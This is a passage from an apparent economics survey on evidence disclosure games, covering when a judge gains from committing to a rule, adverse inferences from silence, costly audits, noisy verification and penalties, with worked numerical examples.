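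Hart and colleagues exclude the uninformative equilibrium with an assumption they call *truth-leaning*, which has two parts. A speaker tells the whole truth if no partial truth would earn her more, and there is always a tiny chance that she reveals everything, perhaps by accident. If no one is expected to show an acceptance letter alone, any professor who does so must have revealed everything by accident, so the dean should pay her 102. Showing the letter is then worthwhile, so the equilibrium no longer holds.

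Hart and colleagues prove that, with truth-leaning, any given type gets the same reward in every equilibrium, and gets that reward under an optimal rule with commitment too. They assume that every type wants the highest reward it can get and that, for any mixture of types, the judge's payoff rises until the reward reaches some ideal level and falls after that. Squared error has this property, as do many other measures, including ones that treat overpayment and underpayment differently.

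The proof extends the reasoning about bad news. In a truth-leaning equilibrium, each message that speakers use comes from the type for whom it is the whole truth, and sometimes also from types who are worth less and are hiding something. The judge gives everyone who sends it the ideal reward for that group. If he could commit, he would still have to reward the types who are hiding something at least as much as the type they imitate, since they could keep imitating it. Rewarding them more would move their reward further from what they are worth. So the best he can do is give the whole group the same reward, as he already does.

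### A defendant's silence

Hart and colleagues apply their theorem to the right to remain silent, which in the United States includes a ban on treating a defendant's refusal to provide information as a sign of guilt. The ban is in effect a binding promise to ignore what silence reveals, and the theorem implies that such a promise cannot make decisions more accurate. They conclude that courts should be allowed to draw adverse inferences from silence. English law moved in this direction in 1994, and suspects are now warned that their defence may suffer if they fail to mention something during questioning that they later rely on in court. Hart and colleagues note that this also gives suspects a reason to tell the whole truth.

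A ban on adverse inferences would make the dean pay 60 for silence, increasing his average squared error from 150 to 225. Without a ban, he pays a silent professor 50 rather than the 30 he would pay if he assumed the worst, because two-thirds of those who say nothing have nothing to show. If everyone were known to have evidence, silence would look so bad that everyone would disclose what they know, as Grossman and Milgrom showed in 1981.

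The adverse inference hurts people who really have no evidence, since they earn 50 instead of the 60 they are worth. A court might consider this kind of error more serious than the opposite kind, just as many people consider it worse to punish the innocent than to acquit the guilty. If the dean treats underpayment as three times as bad as overpayment of the same size, his best salary for silence rises to about 56. This is still below 60, so the added concern for people without evidence weakens the adverse inference but does not remove it.

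The legal conclusion depends on the model's assumptions that everyone wants the most favourable ruling and that people stay silent only to hide evidence. Some defendants may stay silent to protect someone else or because they distrust the police. A ban on drawing inferences from silence may also have purposes other than accuracy, such as reducing police pressure on suspects. The theorem gives no reason to reject a ban that serves those purposes, but it undermines the argument that ignoring silence makes verdicts more accurate.

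### Several speakers who want the same prize

*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the result to several speakers. Its leading example is a dean who has one post to give and several departments that want it. Each department knows how valuable its likely hire would be to the dean and may have evidence of that value. The values are independent, so the dean learns nothing about one department's value from another's.

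Ben-Porath and colleagues divide this problem into a set of *auxiliary games*, each with one speaker. In each game, the dean tries to estimate one department's value as accurately as possible, while the department tries to make his estimate as high as possible. This is the professor's problem again, with an estimate in place of a salary. The dean then gives the post to the department with the highest estimate.

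Suppose that department A has the same evidence and values as the professor. The dean estimates its value at 90 if it proves good news and 50 otherwise. Department B is worth 72 with good news, 48 on average with no evidence and 24 with bad news, with the same probabilities as before. The dean therefore estimates B's value at 72 if it proves good news and 40 otherwise. He gives the post to A unless B proves good news and A does not. The department he chooses is worth about 64 on average, compared with 60 if he always chose A.

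Could the judge do better by committing to some other way of awarding the post? If a department reveals its value exactly, he already makes the best use of that information. Otherwise, several types of the department present the same evidence, and he treats each as having the group's average value.

Some of these types are worth more than the average. The dean would like to identify them and give them the post more often. They would like this too, so if they remain in the group, they must have no evidence that would distinguish them, and a promise cannot give them any.

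Other types are worth less than the average and may be hiding evidence. The dean could persuade them to reveal it by promising them a better chance of getting the post. But he wants the evidence so that he can give them the post less often, and keeping the promise would prevent that.

The optimal rule also needs no randomization, and each department's plan remains best whatever the others know or say. The departments can therefore speak one after another, in any order, without changing the outcome. The assumption of independent values matters here because if the values were related, the dean could use one department's report to test another's, and each department would have to think about what the others might say.

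The theorem covers other kinds of decisions, such as dividing a budget or deciding whether to build a hospital. Types can have opposite preferences, as when some employees would like a task and others would like to avoid it, but they must rank the possible decisions either in the same way or in exactly the reverse way. Ben-Porath and colleagues call this condition *simple type dependence*. Hancart shows that the result can fail when preferences differ in other ways.

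Where the theorem applies, the judge has no reason to pay for the power to commit. Economists can also find the best rule by solving the one-speaker games, which is often easier than searching through all possible promises.

### Showing everything or only one item

The theorems about commitment make different assumptions about what the judge can decide and how much evidence he can see.

| Result | Speakers | Decision | Evidence the judge can see |
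|---|---|---|---|
| Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004 | One | Accept or refuse | One of two facts, chosen by the judge |
| Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006 | One | Accept or refuse | One statement, chosen by the speaker |
| Hart and colleagues | One | A reward of any size | Everything the speaker wants to show |
| Ben-Porath and colleagues | One or more | Any of a finite number of options | Everything the speakers want to show |

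The last two results require normality, which here means being able to present all of one's evidence at once, so they do not cover the employer who has time for only one phone call. Glazer and Rubinstein's theorems cover that employer but not a dean who can choose any salary or must choose among several departments.

Normality also affects whether a judge without commitment can expect to reach the best equilibrium. Hart and colleagues give an example with three equally likely types, worth 0, 1 and 3, in which the judge wants to pay each type what she is worth. The third type can pass as either of the others but cannot prove who she is. In the best equilibrium, she passes as the second type, and the judge pays each of them 2 and the first type nothing. In another equilibrium, she passes as the first type, and the judge pays each of them 1.5 and the second type 1. The average squared error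 is then 3/2 instead of 2/3, yet neither side has a reason to change. Truth-leaning cannot exclude this equilibrium, because the third type cannot tell the whole truth.

Sher (2008), in *Persuasion and Limited Communication*, also found that under normality a single procedure yields both the optimal rule and the equilibrium that supports it, and the judge never needs arbitrary categories of evidence. Without normality he may need them, as when he asks for two favourable experts of the same gender. Such a rule can still be credible, but a judge who has not announced it must rely on speakers to guess which categories he has in mind.

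## When a binding promise does help the judge

The theorems showing that commitment doesn't help the judge assume that speakers either agree about which decisions are better or disagree completely. They also assume that the judge's payoff has a suitable shape, that evidence is accurate, and that looking at it costs nothing. When one of these assumptions fails, a binding promise may help the judge.

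### A professor who does not want the highest salary

Hart and colleagues change their example of the professor and the dean so that the two types of professor want different things. Half the professors have no evidence, are worth 60 and want the highest possible salary. The other half have bad news, are worth 30 and want a salary as close as possible to 50, perhaps because higher pay would bring duties they dislike.

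Without a promise from the dean, a professor who reveals bad news earns 30. If she stays silent, she earns between 45 and 60, depending on how many others like her do the same. Any salary in that range is closer to 50 than 30 is, so she hides the bad news, and the dean pays everyone 45.

| Pay for bad news | Pay for silence | What a professor with bad news does | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
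| 30 (no promise) | 45 | Stays silent | 225 |
| 30 | 75 | Reveals it | 112.5 |
| 30 | 70 | Reveals it | 50 |
| 35 | 65 | Reveals it | 25 |

Hart and colleagues propose the promise in the second row and note that 70 is a better salary for silence than 75. At 70, the salaries for silence and for bad news are both 20 away from what the professor with bad news wants, so she is willing to reveal it. The dean does even better if he also raises the salary for bad news to 35, because he can then lower the salary for silence to 65.

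In the original example, the dean could learn bad news only by paying at least as much for it as for silence, so learning it did him no good. Here he can get the professor with bad news to reveal it by overpaying her for it. He needs a binding promise because a silent professor is then certain to be worth 60, and he would like to pay her exactly that. If the professor with bad news expected him to do so, she would stay silent too.

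A promise can help even when there is no evidence. In an example that Hart and colleagues take from Krishna and Morgan, the right budget for a department is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the department always wants 1/4 more than the right amount. Without a promise, the judge would subtract 1/4 from every request, and the department would ask for more to make up for it. No equilibrium conveys any information, so he grants 1/2 and his average squared error is 1/12. If he promises to grant whatever the department requests, it asks for 1/4 too much and his error falls to 1/16. If he promises to grant requests only up to 3/4, his error falls to 1/24.

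Commitment can also matter when speakers rank the decisions in the same order but disagree about how much better one is than another. Hancart constructs such a case, which we can picture as a choice between a small, a medium and a large grant. Type A has probability 0.4 and no evidence to present. Type B has probability 0.6 and can either prove her type or hide it.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
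| A's payoff | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B's payoff | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Judge's payoff if the speaker is A | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge's payoff if the speaker is B | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |

A judge who recognises B wants to give her the small grant, so without a promise she hides. He then gives everyone the medium grant, for an average payoff of 1.54. Suppose he instead promises the medium grant to anyone who proves she is B, and a lottery to everyone else, with a 30% chance of the small grant and a 70% chance of the large one. B values the lottery at 0.7, the same as the medium grant, so she is willing to reveal herself. The judge's payoff from A rises from 4 to 4.1, and his average payoff rises to 1.58. He could not get this gain without commitment, because he would cut B's grant as soon as she identified herself.

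### Payoffs with a dip or a spike

The shape of the judge's payoff can make a promise valuable even if every speaker wants as much as possible. One of Hart and colleagues' counterexamples has a payoff with a dip in the middle. We can picture the judge as a council that funds a district. The district is equally likely to need a road repair costing 1 million or a tunnel costing 2 million, and half a tunnel is worse than none. If the district needs only the repair, it can prove this or hide it. If it needs the tunnel, it has no evidence to show.

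| Council's payoff from giving | 0 | 1 million | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| District needs a repair | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| District needs a tunnel | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Without a promise, the council gives 2 million to a silent district, because the district is at least as likely to need a tunnel as a repair. The district therefore stays silent whatever it needs, and the council's average payoff is 1/2. If the council promises 1 million for proof that a repair is enough and nothing for silence, a district that needs a repair provides the proof, and the average payoff rises to 1. But silence then reveals that the district needs a tunnel, so the council would rather break its promise and build one.

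The council can also gain by randomizing. If the district cares only about the average amount it receives, the council can promise to toss a coin between 0 and 2 million when the district is silent. A district that needs a repair expects 1 million whether it comes forward or stays silent, so it is still willing to come forward, and the council's average payoff rises to 1.25. Sher's concavity condition rules out such dips, so it excludes this case, in which both commitment and randomization have value.

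Commitment is worth far more in an example by Ben-Porath and colleagues. The speaker's value is a whole number from 1 to 1000, and she wants the judge to name as high a number as possible. The value 1000 has probability 2/1001, and each of the others has probability 1/1001. She can prove her value unless it is 1000, in which case she has no evidence. The judge gets a payoff of 1 if he names her value exactly and 0 otherwise.

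When the speaker is silent, the judge's best guess is 1000, because it is at least twice as likely as any other value. Everyone therefore stays silent, and he is right with probability 2/1001. If he instead promises to name 0 whenever a speaker is silent, everyone who has evidence shows it. He is then wrong about a speaker worth 1000 but right about all the others, which gives him a 999/1001 probability of being right.

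If the judge wanted to minimise squared error instead, naming 0 for a speaker worth 1000 would produce a very large error. He could reduce it by raising the number he names for silence, though this would add small errors about speakers with low values. He would stop at about 62, the average value of the speakers who then stay silent (those worth 61 or less and the one worth 1000). He would name the same number without a promise, so the promise would not help him.

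### Evidence that can mislead

A speaker who shows a document usually knows what the judge will see, but a lawyer who calls a witness cannot be certain what the witness will say, though she may know more about it than the judge. Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, argues that the standard models implicitly treat evidence as perfectly accurate, and shows that the no-gain result can fail when it is not. An earlier version with the same title, Silva (2018), makes the stronger claim that commitment has value unless the evidence is perfectly accurate. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, place Silva's model in a broad class in which the speaker chooses a source of evidence and chance affects what it reveals.

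An example shows how a promise can help. Suppose a professor is equally likely to be strong (worth 90) or weak (worth 30). The dean asks her which she is, then calls a referee, who always praises a strong professor and praises a weak one half the time. The professor cares only about her average salary, and the dean cannot pay her less than 30.

Without a promise, every professor claims to be strong. Two-thirds of the professors the referee praises are strong, so the dean pays 70 after praise and 30 after criticism. A weak professor therefore earns 50 on average. The dean could promise her a fixed 50 for admitting that she is weak, and she would accept.

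| | Strong professor earns | Weak professor earns | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 70 | 70 or 30, with equal chances | 600 |
| 50 for admitting weakness, 70 for praise | 70 | 50 | 400 |
| 54 for admitting weakness, 78 for praise | 78 | 54 | 360 |

The promise helps the dean because it replaces the weak professor's gamble with a certain salary that she likes equally well, and large errors hurt him disproportionately. It has to be binding because once she has admitted that she is weak, he would like to pay her only 30. If the evidence were perfectly accurate, she would face no gamble to replace.

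If the dean can only hire or refuse, this gain disappears. A weak professor who claims to be strong gets the job half the time. The dean could get her to tell the truth by promising to hire her half the time anyway, but he would make just as many mistakes. Silva (2024), in *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, studies a judge who makes a yes-or-no decision after seeing an imperfect signal, and notes that the judge can always get the best achievable result in some equilibrium without commitment. This holds even when listening is useful. For example, a firm that lets workers choose whether to be judged mainly on technical or social skills will still want to follow each worker's choice afterwards.

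A binding promise can matter even for a yes-or-no decision if speakers can influence the evidence. *Testing under Information Manipulation* (Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, 2021) studies a judge who sets a standard of evidence in advance to discourage undeserving speakers from improving their evidence and encourage deserving ones to do so. If the effect on undeserving speakers is stronger and most speakers are probably undeserving, he should set a higher standard than he would want to apply after seeing the evidence. If most are probably deserving, he should set a lower one.

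Some judges have only partial commitment, because they can sign a contract but cannot refuse to renegotiate it. In the referee example, a professor who admits that she is weak can hold the dean to the 54 he promised. But if a professor claimed to be strong and was then praised, that would prove she is strong, and she and the dean would both prefer a salary of 90 to the promised 78. Weak professors would expect this and claim to be strong, since an even chance of 90 or 30 averages 60, which is more than 54. Silva (2017), in *Renegotiation proof mechanism design with imperfect type verification*, finds that under the best contract that survives renegotiation, all types above a threshold claim to be the highest type.

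### Checks that cost money

When a check costs money, a judge may threaten to check and then have no reason to do so. Suppose a customer can file an honest insurance claim or exaggerate it by 40. A check costs the insurer 10 and always exposes a lie, and a customer caught lying pays a fine of 60 to the state. Each cell shows the customer's payoff followed by the insurer's, relative to an unchecked honest claim.

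| | Insurer checks | Insurer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer is honest | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |
| Customer lies | −60, −10 | 40, −40 |

If the insurer always checked, the customer would be honest and the checks would waste money. If it never checked, she would lie, and checking would be worthwhile. So in the only equilibrium, both act at random. The insurer checks 40% of the time, which makes the customer indifferent between lying and being honest, because her expected gain from lying (0.6 × 40) equals her expected loss (0.4 × 60). The customer lies 25% of the time, which makes the insurer indifferent between spending 10 on a check and losing 0.25 × 40 on average without one. Either way, the insurer loses 10 on average.

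If an insurer can commit to checking just over 40% of claims, customers do best by being honest. The insurer then pays for the checks but loses nothing to lies, so its average loss is only about 4. Without commitment, it would want to stop checking as soon as customers became honest.

The alignment condition fails in this game. When the insurer checks exactly 40% of claims, the customer does equally well by being honest or lying, but the insurer loses 4 if the customer is honest and 28 if the customer lies.

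A higher fine helps only an insurer with commitment. If the fine rises from 60 to 160, the insurer needs to check only 20% of claims to deter lying, so its loss with commitment falls to about 2. Without commitment, it also checks 20% of claims in equilibrium, but customers still lie 25% of the time and it still loses 10. This is because the lying rate must leave the insurer indifferent between checking and not checking, and the higher fine doesn't change the insurer's payoffs. Cheaper checks would help the insurer with or without commitment. If a check cost 5 and the fine stayed at 60, the insurer would lose about 2 with commitment. Without it, customers would lie 12.5% of the time and the insurer would lose 5.

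### Reaching the best equilibrium

Without a promise, the parties may also reach a poor equilibrium, like the one in which professors hide even their acceptance letters and everyone earns 60. Hart and colleagues use truth-leaning to rule out that equilibrium.

*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) offers another reason to expect the better outcome. It studies equilibria in which no group of types could gain by jointly changing what they disclose. The silent equilibrium fails this test, because the professors with an acceptance letter could all show it, hide any rejection and earn 90 instead. Except in special borderline cases, the test selects the same outcome as truth-leaning or commitment in this kind of game. But it requires types to coordinate, which a judge who can announce a binding rule does not have to rely on.

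### Speakers who dislike hiding the truth

Osun and Ozbay (2025), in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, tested the no-gain result in a laboratory experiment. One participant had evidence about the quality of their work and could disclose all, some or none of it, but could not invent any. A second participant set the first one's pay and wanted it to match the true quality. In one version, the second participant chose the pay after seeing the disclosure. In the other, the second participant committed in advance to the pay for each possible piece of evidence and for silence.

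Theory predicts the same outcome with or without commitment, but Osun and Ozbay found that commitment made the pay more accurate and raised it overall. They attribute the difference to *lying aversion*, a dislike of deception strong enough that some people reveal bad news even when it lowers their pay. The participants in Burdea and colleagues' card experiment who admitted to undeserving hands behaved similarly.

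Hart and colleagues' original professor, who is worth 90, 60 or 30 depending on her evidence, shows why this makes a promise useful. Suppose that hiding bad news bothers her as much as losing 15 in salary. Without a promise, the dean pays 50 for silence, and she still hides bad news because 50 − 15 is more than the 30 she would earn by revealing it. If the dean instead promises to pay 40 for bad news and 55 for silence, she is willing to reveal it, and the dean's average squared error falls from 150 to 37.5.

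The dean can now pay less for bad news than for silence and still learn it. If her dislike of hiding bad news were worth only 1, the best promise would reduce his error only from 150 to about 140, so the theorem remains nearly true when lying aversion is weak. The example doesn't explain why commitment also raised overall pay in the experiment, since the average salary is 60 with or without the promise.

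## How much one check can reveal about a report with many parts

An employer setting a salary may want to know all of a candidate's skills but have time to test only one. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, found that one exact check is often enough to make the speaker reveal everything.

In their opening example, a firm wants to estimate the sum of a candidate's skills in maths and coding, and the candidate wants the estimate to be as high as possible. Suppose each skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. If the firm always gives the maths test, it learns nothing about her coding. If it lets her choose the test, she picks her better skill, so the firm also learns that the other is lower, but not by how much.

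To learn both skills, the firm can ask the candidate what share of her total skill is in maths, then give her the maths test with a probability equal to that share and the coding test otherwise. Together, the share and the test result determine both skills. The table shows what happens if a candidate with 6 in maths and 3 in coding claims various shares.

| Claimed share of maths | Estimated total after maths test | Estimated total after coding test | Average estimate |
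|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 18 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 2/3 (the truth) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 12 | 9 |

If she understates her share of maths, a maths test makes her look better than she is, but a coding test makes her look worse. The two effects cancel out on average, so she gains nothing by lying. If she dislikes risk, she strictly prefers to tell the truth, which gives her 9 for certain.

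### Skills that substitute for or complement each other

In the general model, the speaker's payoff depends on what the judge finally believes, and never falls when he forms a higher opinion of one of her facts. He cannot choose this payoff directly. For example, he might be an interviewer who must report honestly to whoever sets salaries. He commits only to the probability of checking each fact after each possible report. If the check contradicts her report, he assumes the worst about all her facts, which gives her a payoff of 0.

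Whether he can learn everything depends on how the facts combine. A payoff is *submodular* if having one skill never makes another more valuable, and *supermodular* if it never makes another less valuable. When the values of the skills simply add up, the payoff is both. The table gives an example of each kind.

| Candidate's payoff if believed to have | Neither skill | Maths only | Coding only | Both |
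|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills add up | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Submodular | 0 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Supermodular | 0 | 6 | 4 | 12 |

In the submodular case, a candidate who knows only maths could claim both skills and get 8 whenever the judge tests maths. She gets 6 if she is honest, so he can deter the lie by testing maths at most 75% of the time (6/8). To deter a candidate who knows only coding, he must test coding at most 50% of the time (4/8). He can meet both limits by testing maths with any probability from 50% to 75%, and coding otherwise.

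If the skills' values are additive, the limits are 60% and 40%, which total exactly 100%, so only one pair of probabilities works. In the supermodular case, the limits are 50% and 33%. These total less than 100%, so whatever the judge does, at least one of the two candidates will gain by claiming both skills.

Suppose that in the submodular case the judge tests maths 60% of the time when a candidate claims both skills. If she claims only one skill, he tests that one. The table shows what each candidate can expect from each claim.

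| True skills | Honest report | Claims maths only | Claims coding only | Claims both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maths only | 6 | 6 (honest) | 0 | 4.8 |
| Coding only | 4 | 0 | 4 (honest) | 3.2 |
| Both | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 (honest) |

Claiming to have neither skill gives everyone 0, so no lie pays.

### More than two facts

Carroll and Egorov give a simple way to choose the probability of checking each fact, for any submodular payoff. The judge lists the claimed facts in a fixed order and works out how much each one adds to the payoff of those before it. He then checks each fact with probability equal to its share of the total.

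Suppose that one skill is worth 6, any two are worth 10 and all three are worth 12. Counted in order, the skills add 6, 4 and 2, so when a candidate claims all three, the judge tests one of them, chosen in proportion to these amounts, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A candidate who has only the second and third skills but claims all three would pass half the time, so she would get 6 on average, less than the 10 she would get by being honest.

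This works because a liar's expected payoff is the sum of the amounts assigned to the skills she really has. The judge calculated each amount as an addition to all the earlier skills on the list, some of which she lacks. Under a submodular payoff, a skill adds at least as much when some of the others are removed. So her real skills alone are worth at least as much as the payoff she can expect from lying.

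Strictly supermodular payoffs never allow full learning, because a full set of skills is worth more than the sum of its parts. The judge can sometimes learn everything when the payoff is neither submodular nor strictly supermodular. Suppose one skill is worth 4, two are worth 7 and three are worth 10.5, so the third adds more than the second. The judge can still learn everything by testing one claimed skill, with each equally likely to be chosen. A candidate with two skills who claimed three would expect 2/3 × 10.5 = 7, the same as from telling the truth.

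If three skills were worth 11, full learning would be impossible. To stop a candidate with two skills from claiming the third, the judge would have to test the missing one with probability at least 4/11. Any of the three could be missing, so each would have to be tested with at least that probability, and the total would exceed 1. Carroll and Egorov's exact condition for full learning combines all the limits of this kind. With two facts, it requires only that the payoff for both be no greater than the sum of the payoffs for each alone.

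### What the judge must be willing to do

A judge who assumes the worst about a liar can end up ignoring what the check has shown. Suppose a post requires only one skill, so the candidate's payoff equals the higher of her two scores as the judge sees them. She has 1 in maths and 1 in coding but claims 1 and 2. Under Carroll and Egorov's recipe, the judge tests each skill half the time. If he tests maths, he believes her claim and she gets 2. If he tests coding, he catches the lie. When being caught gives her 0, she expects 1 from lying, the same as from honesty. But if the judge must believe the coding score of 1 he has just seen, being caught still gives her 1, and she expects 1.5 from lying.

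The judge can solve this by always testing the skill with the higher claimed score. Carroll and Egorov prove that suitable probabilities exist for every submodular payoff, even when the judge has to believe what he sees, but they have no general formula for the probabilities.

The judge may also need to commit to his testing rule in advance. Once a candidate has honestly reported all her scores, he believes her and would rather skip a test that costs even a little. When he asks only for the share of each skill, he still needs a test to find out how skilled she is overall. He expects to learn the same total from either test, so he is willing to choose between them with the promised probabilities. In that version, he needs neither commitment nor knowledge of how common each type of candidate is.

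### Why a yes-or-no decision reveals less

In these examples, candidates who lie risk losing what they would get by telling the truth. A candidate with one skill is sure of 6 if she is honest, and she loses it if the judge catches her lying. If the judge only accepts or refuses, a speaker who would be refused for telling the truth loses nothing by lying. Any chance of being accepted makes the lie worthwhile, so the judge would have to catch every such liar with certainty to deter them.

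Suppose the employer in the two-jobs example pays 5 for each job that went well. If a candidate claims two good jobs, he can toss a coin to decide whom to ring, and pay her nothing if he catches her lying. A candidate with one good job would get 10 half the time by lying, which averages to the same 5 she gets by being honest. The employer learns the truth about everyone. If he instead hires only candidates with two good jobs, GB and BG candidates get nothing by being honest, and the L-principle's minimum of one mistake in four applies.

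In Carroll and Egorov's terms, a yes-or-no decision is a payoff with only two values. If better facts never hurt the speaker, their condition implies that the judge can avoid all mistakes only if every deserving type of speaker has one fact that would justify acceptance even if her other facts were the worst possible. This is true when one good job is enough to qualify, but not when two numbers must add up to at least 1, because someone with 0.6 and 0.5 needs both.

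*Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) shows the limits of a yes-or-no decision when a seller describes a product whose attributes are each good or bad. The buyer can check one attribute before deciding whether to buy, and he cannot commit to a rule. If he buys a product with j good attributes with probability q, he must buy one with j − 1 good attributes with probability at least q(j − 1)/j. Each probability is an average over all products with the given number of good attributes.

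To prove this, take a product with j good attributes and make one of them bad. The seller can still describe it as before, and the buyer will notice only if he checks the changed attribute. On average over the j attributes that could have changed, the seller keeps at least (j − 1)/j of her original chance of a sale. So a buyer who always buys products with four good attributes must also buy those with three at least 3/4 of the time, those with two at least half the time, and those with one at least 1/4 of the time.

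Ball and Gao also find equilibria in which the seller names her k best attributes without ranking them. The buyer checks one of these at random and buys the product if that attribute is good. In one of their examples, the product has four attributes, the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and the buyer values the product at that number. The table shows the results at a price of 2.

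| What the buyer does | Chance of a sale | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Checks any attribute, without advice | 50% | 0.50 |
| Checks one of the seller's best two | 70% | 0.50 |
| Checks one of the seller's best three | 60% | 0.53 |

A buyer who saw all four attributes would gain 0.60 on average. The bound on the chances of a sale implies that no rule with a single check can give him more than 0.53, even if he commits to the rule in advance. At this price, advice about the best two attributes helps only the seller. The buyer wrongly refuses fewer products, but he also buys more that are worth less than he pays.

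### Tests that a liar may pass

A full report is also risky for an honest speaker if the check can err, because the judge will treat any mismatch as a lie. In Ball and Kattwinkel's model, each check is a pass-fail test of the speaker's whole type. Each type passes each test with a known probability, so a liar may pass a test meant for another type. The judge commits in advance to which test he will give after each claim and what he will decide after a pass or a fail. The speaker can fail a test on purpose, and the judge cannot tell whether she tried.

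Ball and Kattwinkel ask when a judge who has many tests available can ignore most of them. Suppose an employer can use either of two tests to check someone's claim to be a programmer.

| Chance of passing | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 90% | 60% |
| Designer | 30% | 40% |

He can replace test B with test A by accepting two-thirds of those who pass A, chosen at random. A programmer's chance of being accepted is still 60%, and a designer's falls from 40% to 20%. Ball and Kattwinkel call test A *more discerning* for programmers because he can convert its results in a way that keeps programmers' chances the same and raises nobody else's. The conversion must not reward failing, or people would fail on purpose.

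Suppose some candidates are managers, who pass test A 70% of the time and test B 40% of the time. The same conversion would raise a manager's chance of passing from 40% to 47%, and no other conversion avoids this problem. Test A can then no longer fully replace test B, and the employer may need both.

Suppose each type has a test that is more discerning for that type than all the others. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that the judge can then always give that test to a person who claims to be that type and lose nothing by it, whatever decision he has to make. They also prove that no other fixed assignment of tests to types is good enough for every decision.

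When honest speakers always pass their own tests, one condition determines whether the assigned tests are good enough. For any three types, the chance that type 1 passes type 3's test must be at least the chance that type 1 passes type 2's test times the chance that type 2 passes type 3's test. For example, if a weak candidate can pass as middling half the time, and a middling one can pass as strong half the time, the weak candidate must be able to pass as strong at least a quarter of the time. Green and Laffont's weak candidate, who can always pass as middling but never as strong, violates this condition. When every chance is 0 or 1, the condition is the same as Green and Laffont's nested range condition.

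Noise limits what the judge can achieve with a yes-or-no decision. Suppose each type of speaker has her own document, and a false document passes the test 10% of the time. If half the speakers deserve acceptance, a judge who accepts everyone who passes the test for a deserving type is wrong in 5% of cases.

A noisy test can deter a speaker who has something to lose from lying. Ball and Kattwinkel show this with a seller who can partly verify what a product is worth to each buyer. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, production is free, and a buyer can pass as someone whose value differs by d with probability e^(−d). The seller would charge everyone 0.50 without tests. With them, the best rule is to sell to buyers with values of at least 0.43, at prices that rise from 0.43 to 0.57.

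A buyer with a value of 1 could claim a value of 0.43 to get the lowest price, but she would pass the test only 57% of the time and get nothing otherwise. Her expected gain would be 0.32, compared with 0.43 if she is honest. The rule assumes that buyers can always walk away. If the seller could impose unlimited penalties for failing, even a noisy test would be almost as good as a perfect one.

### When self-appraisals help

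A firm deciding whether to promote a worker often sees noisy evidence that it did not choose, such as her sales record. In the 2024 paper on imperfect verification, Silva studies whether the firm can decide better if it also asks her to appraise herself. She knows everything about her merit that the evidence could reveal, but when she speaks she does not yet know what it will show. The firm can commit to a rule but, as explained earlier, does not need to.

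If workers differ only in overall ability, and better sales are always stronger evidence that a worker deserves promotion, the self-appraisal is useless. Suppose the firm lets workers choose among several standards for promotion. For each deserving worker, it can replace her standard with a minimum sales record that gives her the same chance of promotion. Good sales are relatively more common among deserving workers, so this change cannot help undeserving ones. Once every standard is a minimum sales record, everyone chooses the lowest, so the firm might as well use a single standard.

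When there are several skills, good workers can excel at different ones. Suppose a quarter of workers have strong technical skills only, a quarter have strong social skills only, and half have neither. The firm wants to promote both kinds of specialist. It receives a separate report on each skill. Each report is good with probability 80% if the skill is strong and 20% if it is weak.

| Rule | Specialists refused | Others promoted | Mistake probability |
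|---|---|---|---|
| Promote if either report is good | 16% | 36% | 26% |
| Promote if the report on the skill she names is good | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The first rule is the best one that ignores what the worker says. Letting her name a skill works better because the firm no longer promotes people for a lucky report on a skill they didn't claim. A specialist names her real strength, and a worker with neither skill has the same 20% chance whichever skill she names.

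Silva proves that two conditions together are enough for self-appraisals to help. First, the firm wants to promote anyone who has the highest level of at least one skill. Second, for some skill, there are two results such that the firm would promote a worker with the lower result if her other results were the best possible, but refuse a worker with the higher result if her other results were the worst possible.

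Asking workers about their strengths does not always help, even when they can have several skills. If we add workers who are strong in both skills and make all four types equally likely, the best rule is to promote anyone with at least one good report. This rule makes mistakes in 18% of cases, and asking cannot reduce that.

It is also not always necessary to have several skills. In another of Silva's examples, a seller knows a product's quality, and the buyer gets a signal that is most likely to show the true level and equally likely to show each of the wrong ones. The buyer can ask the seller to state the quality and buy only if the signal matches. A seller with a good product then does best to tell the truth, because this gives her the best chance of a match. With a sales record, by contrast, a better result always makes it more likely that the worker deserves promotion, whatever she has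 said.

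## Random audits and bounded penalties

A penalty gives the speaker something to lose by lying. Suppose a lie gains her g if the judge doesn't check it and costs her F if he does, both compared with telling the truth. If he checks with probability p, the lie is worth (1 − p)g − pF on average. Honesty is at least as good when

p ≥ g/(g + F).

If a lie gains 100 and the penalty for getting caught is 300, the judge has to check one report in four. If there is no penalty, he has to check every report. The same condition applies to the insurer who had to check 40% of claims, where the gain was 40 and the fine was 60.

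| Loss when caught (F) | Share of reports to check when g = 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 25% |
| 900 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 1% |

A cap on the penalty therefore sets a minimum rate of checking. If the law limits the loss to 300, the judge must check at least a quarter of reports to deter a lie worth 100. The formula assumes that the speaker cares only about her average payoff and knows the odds, and that the judge carries out the checks he promised even though he is tempted to skip them when he expects honest reports.

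A penalty can also remove mistakes that are otherwise unavoidable. In the two-jobs example with the stricter standard, an employer who can't impose a penalty errs at least one time in four. Suppose the new job is worth 100 to the candidate and the employer can fine her 100 for a false report. He asks about both past jobs and tosses a coin to decide which former employer to call. A candidate with one good past job who claims two gets the new job half the time and pays the fine half the time, so she gains nothing by lying. A slightly higher fine makes honesty strictly better, and the employer makes no mistakes. With n facts and one check, a lie about a single fact is caught with probability 1/n, so the fine must be at least n − 1 times the value of the new job.

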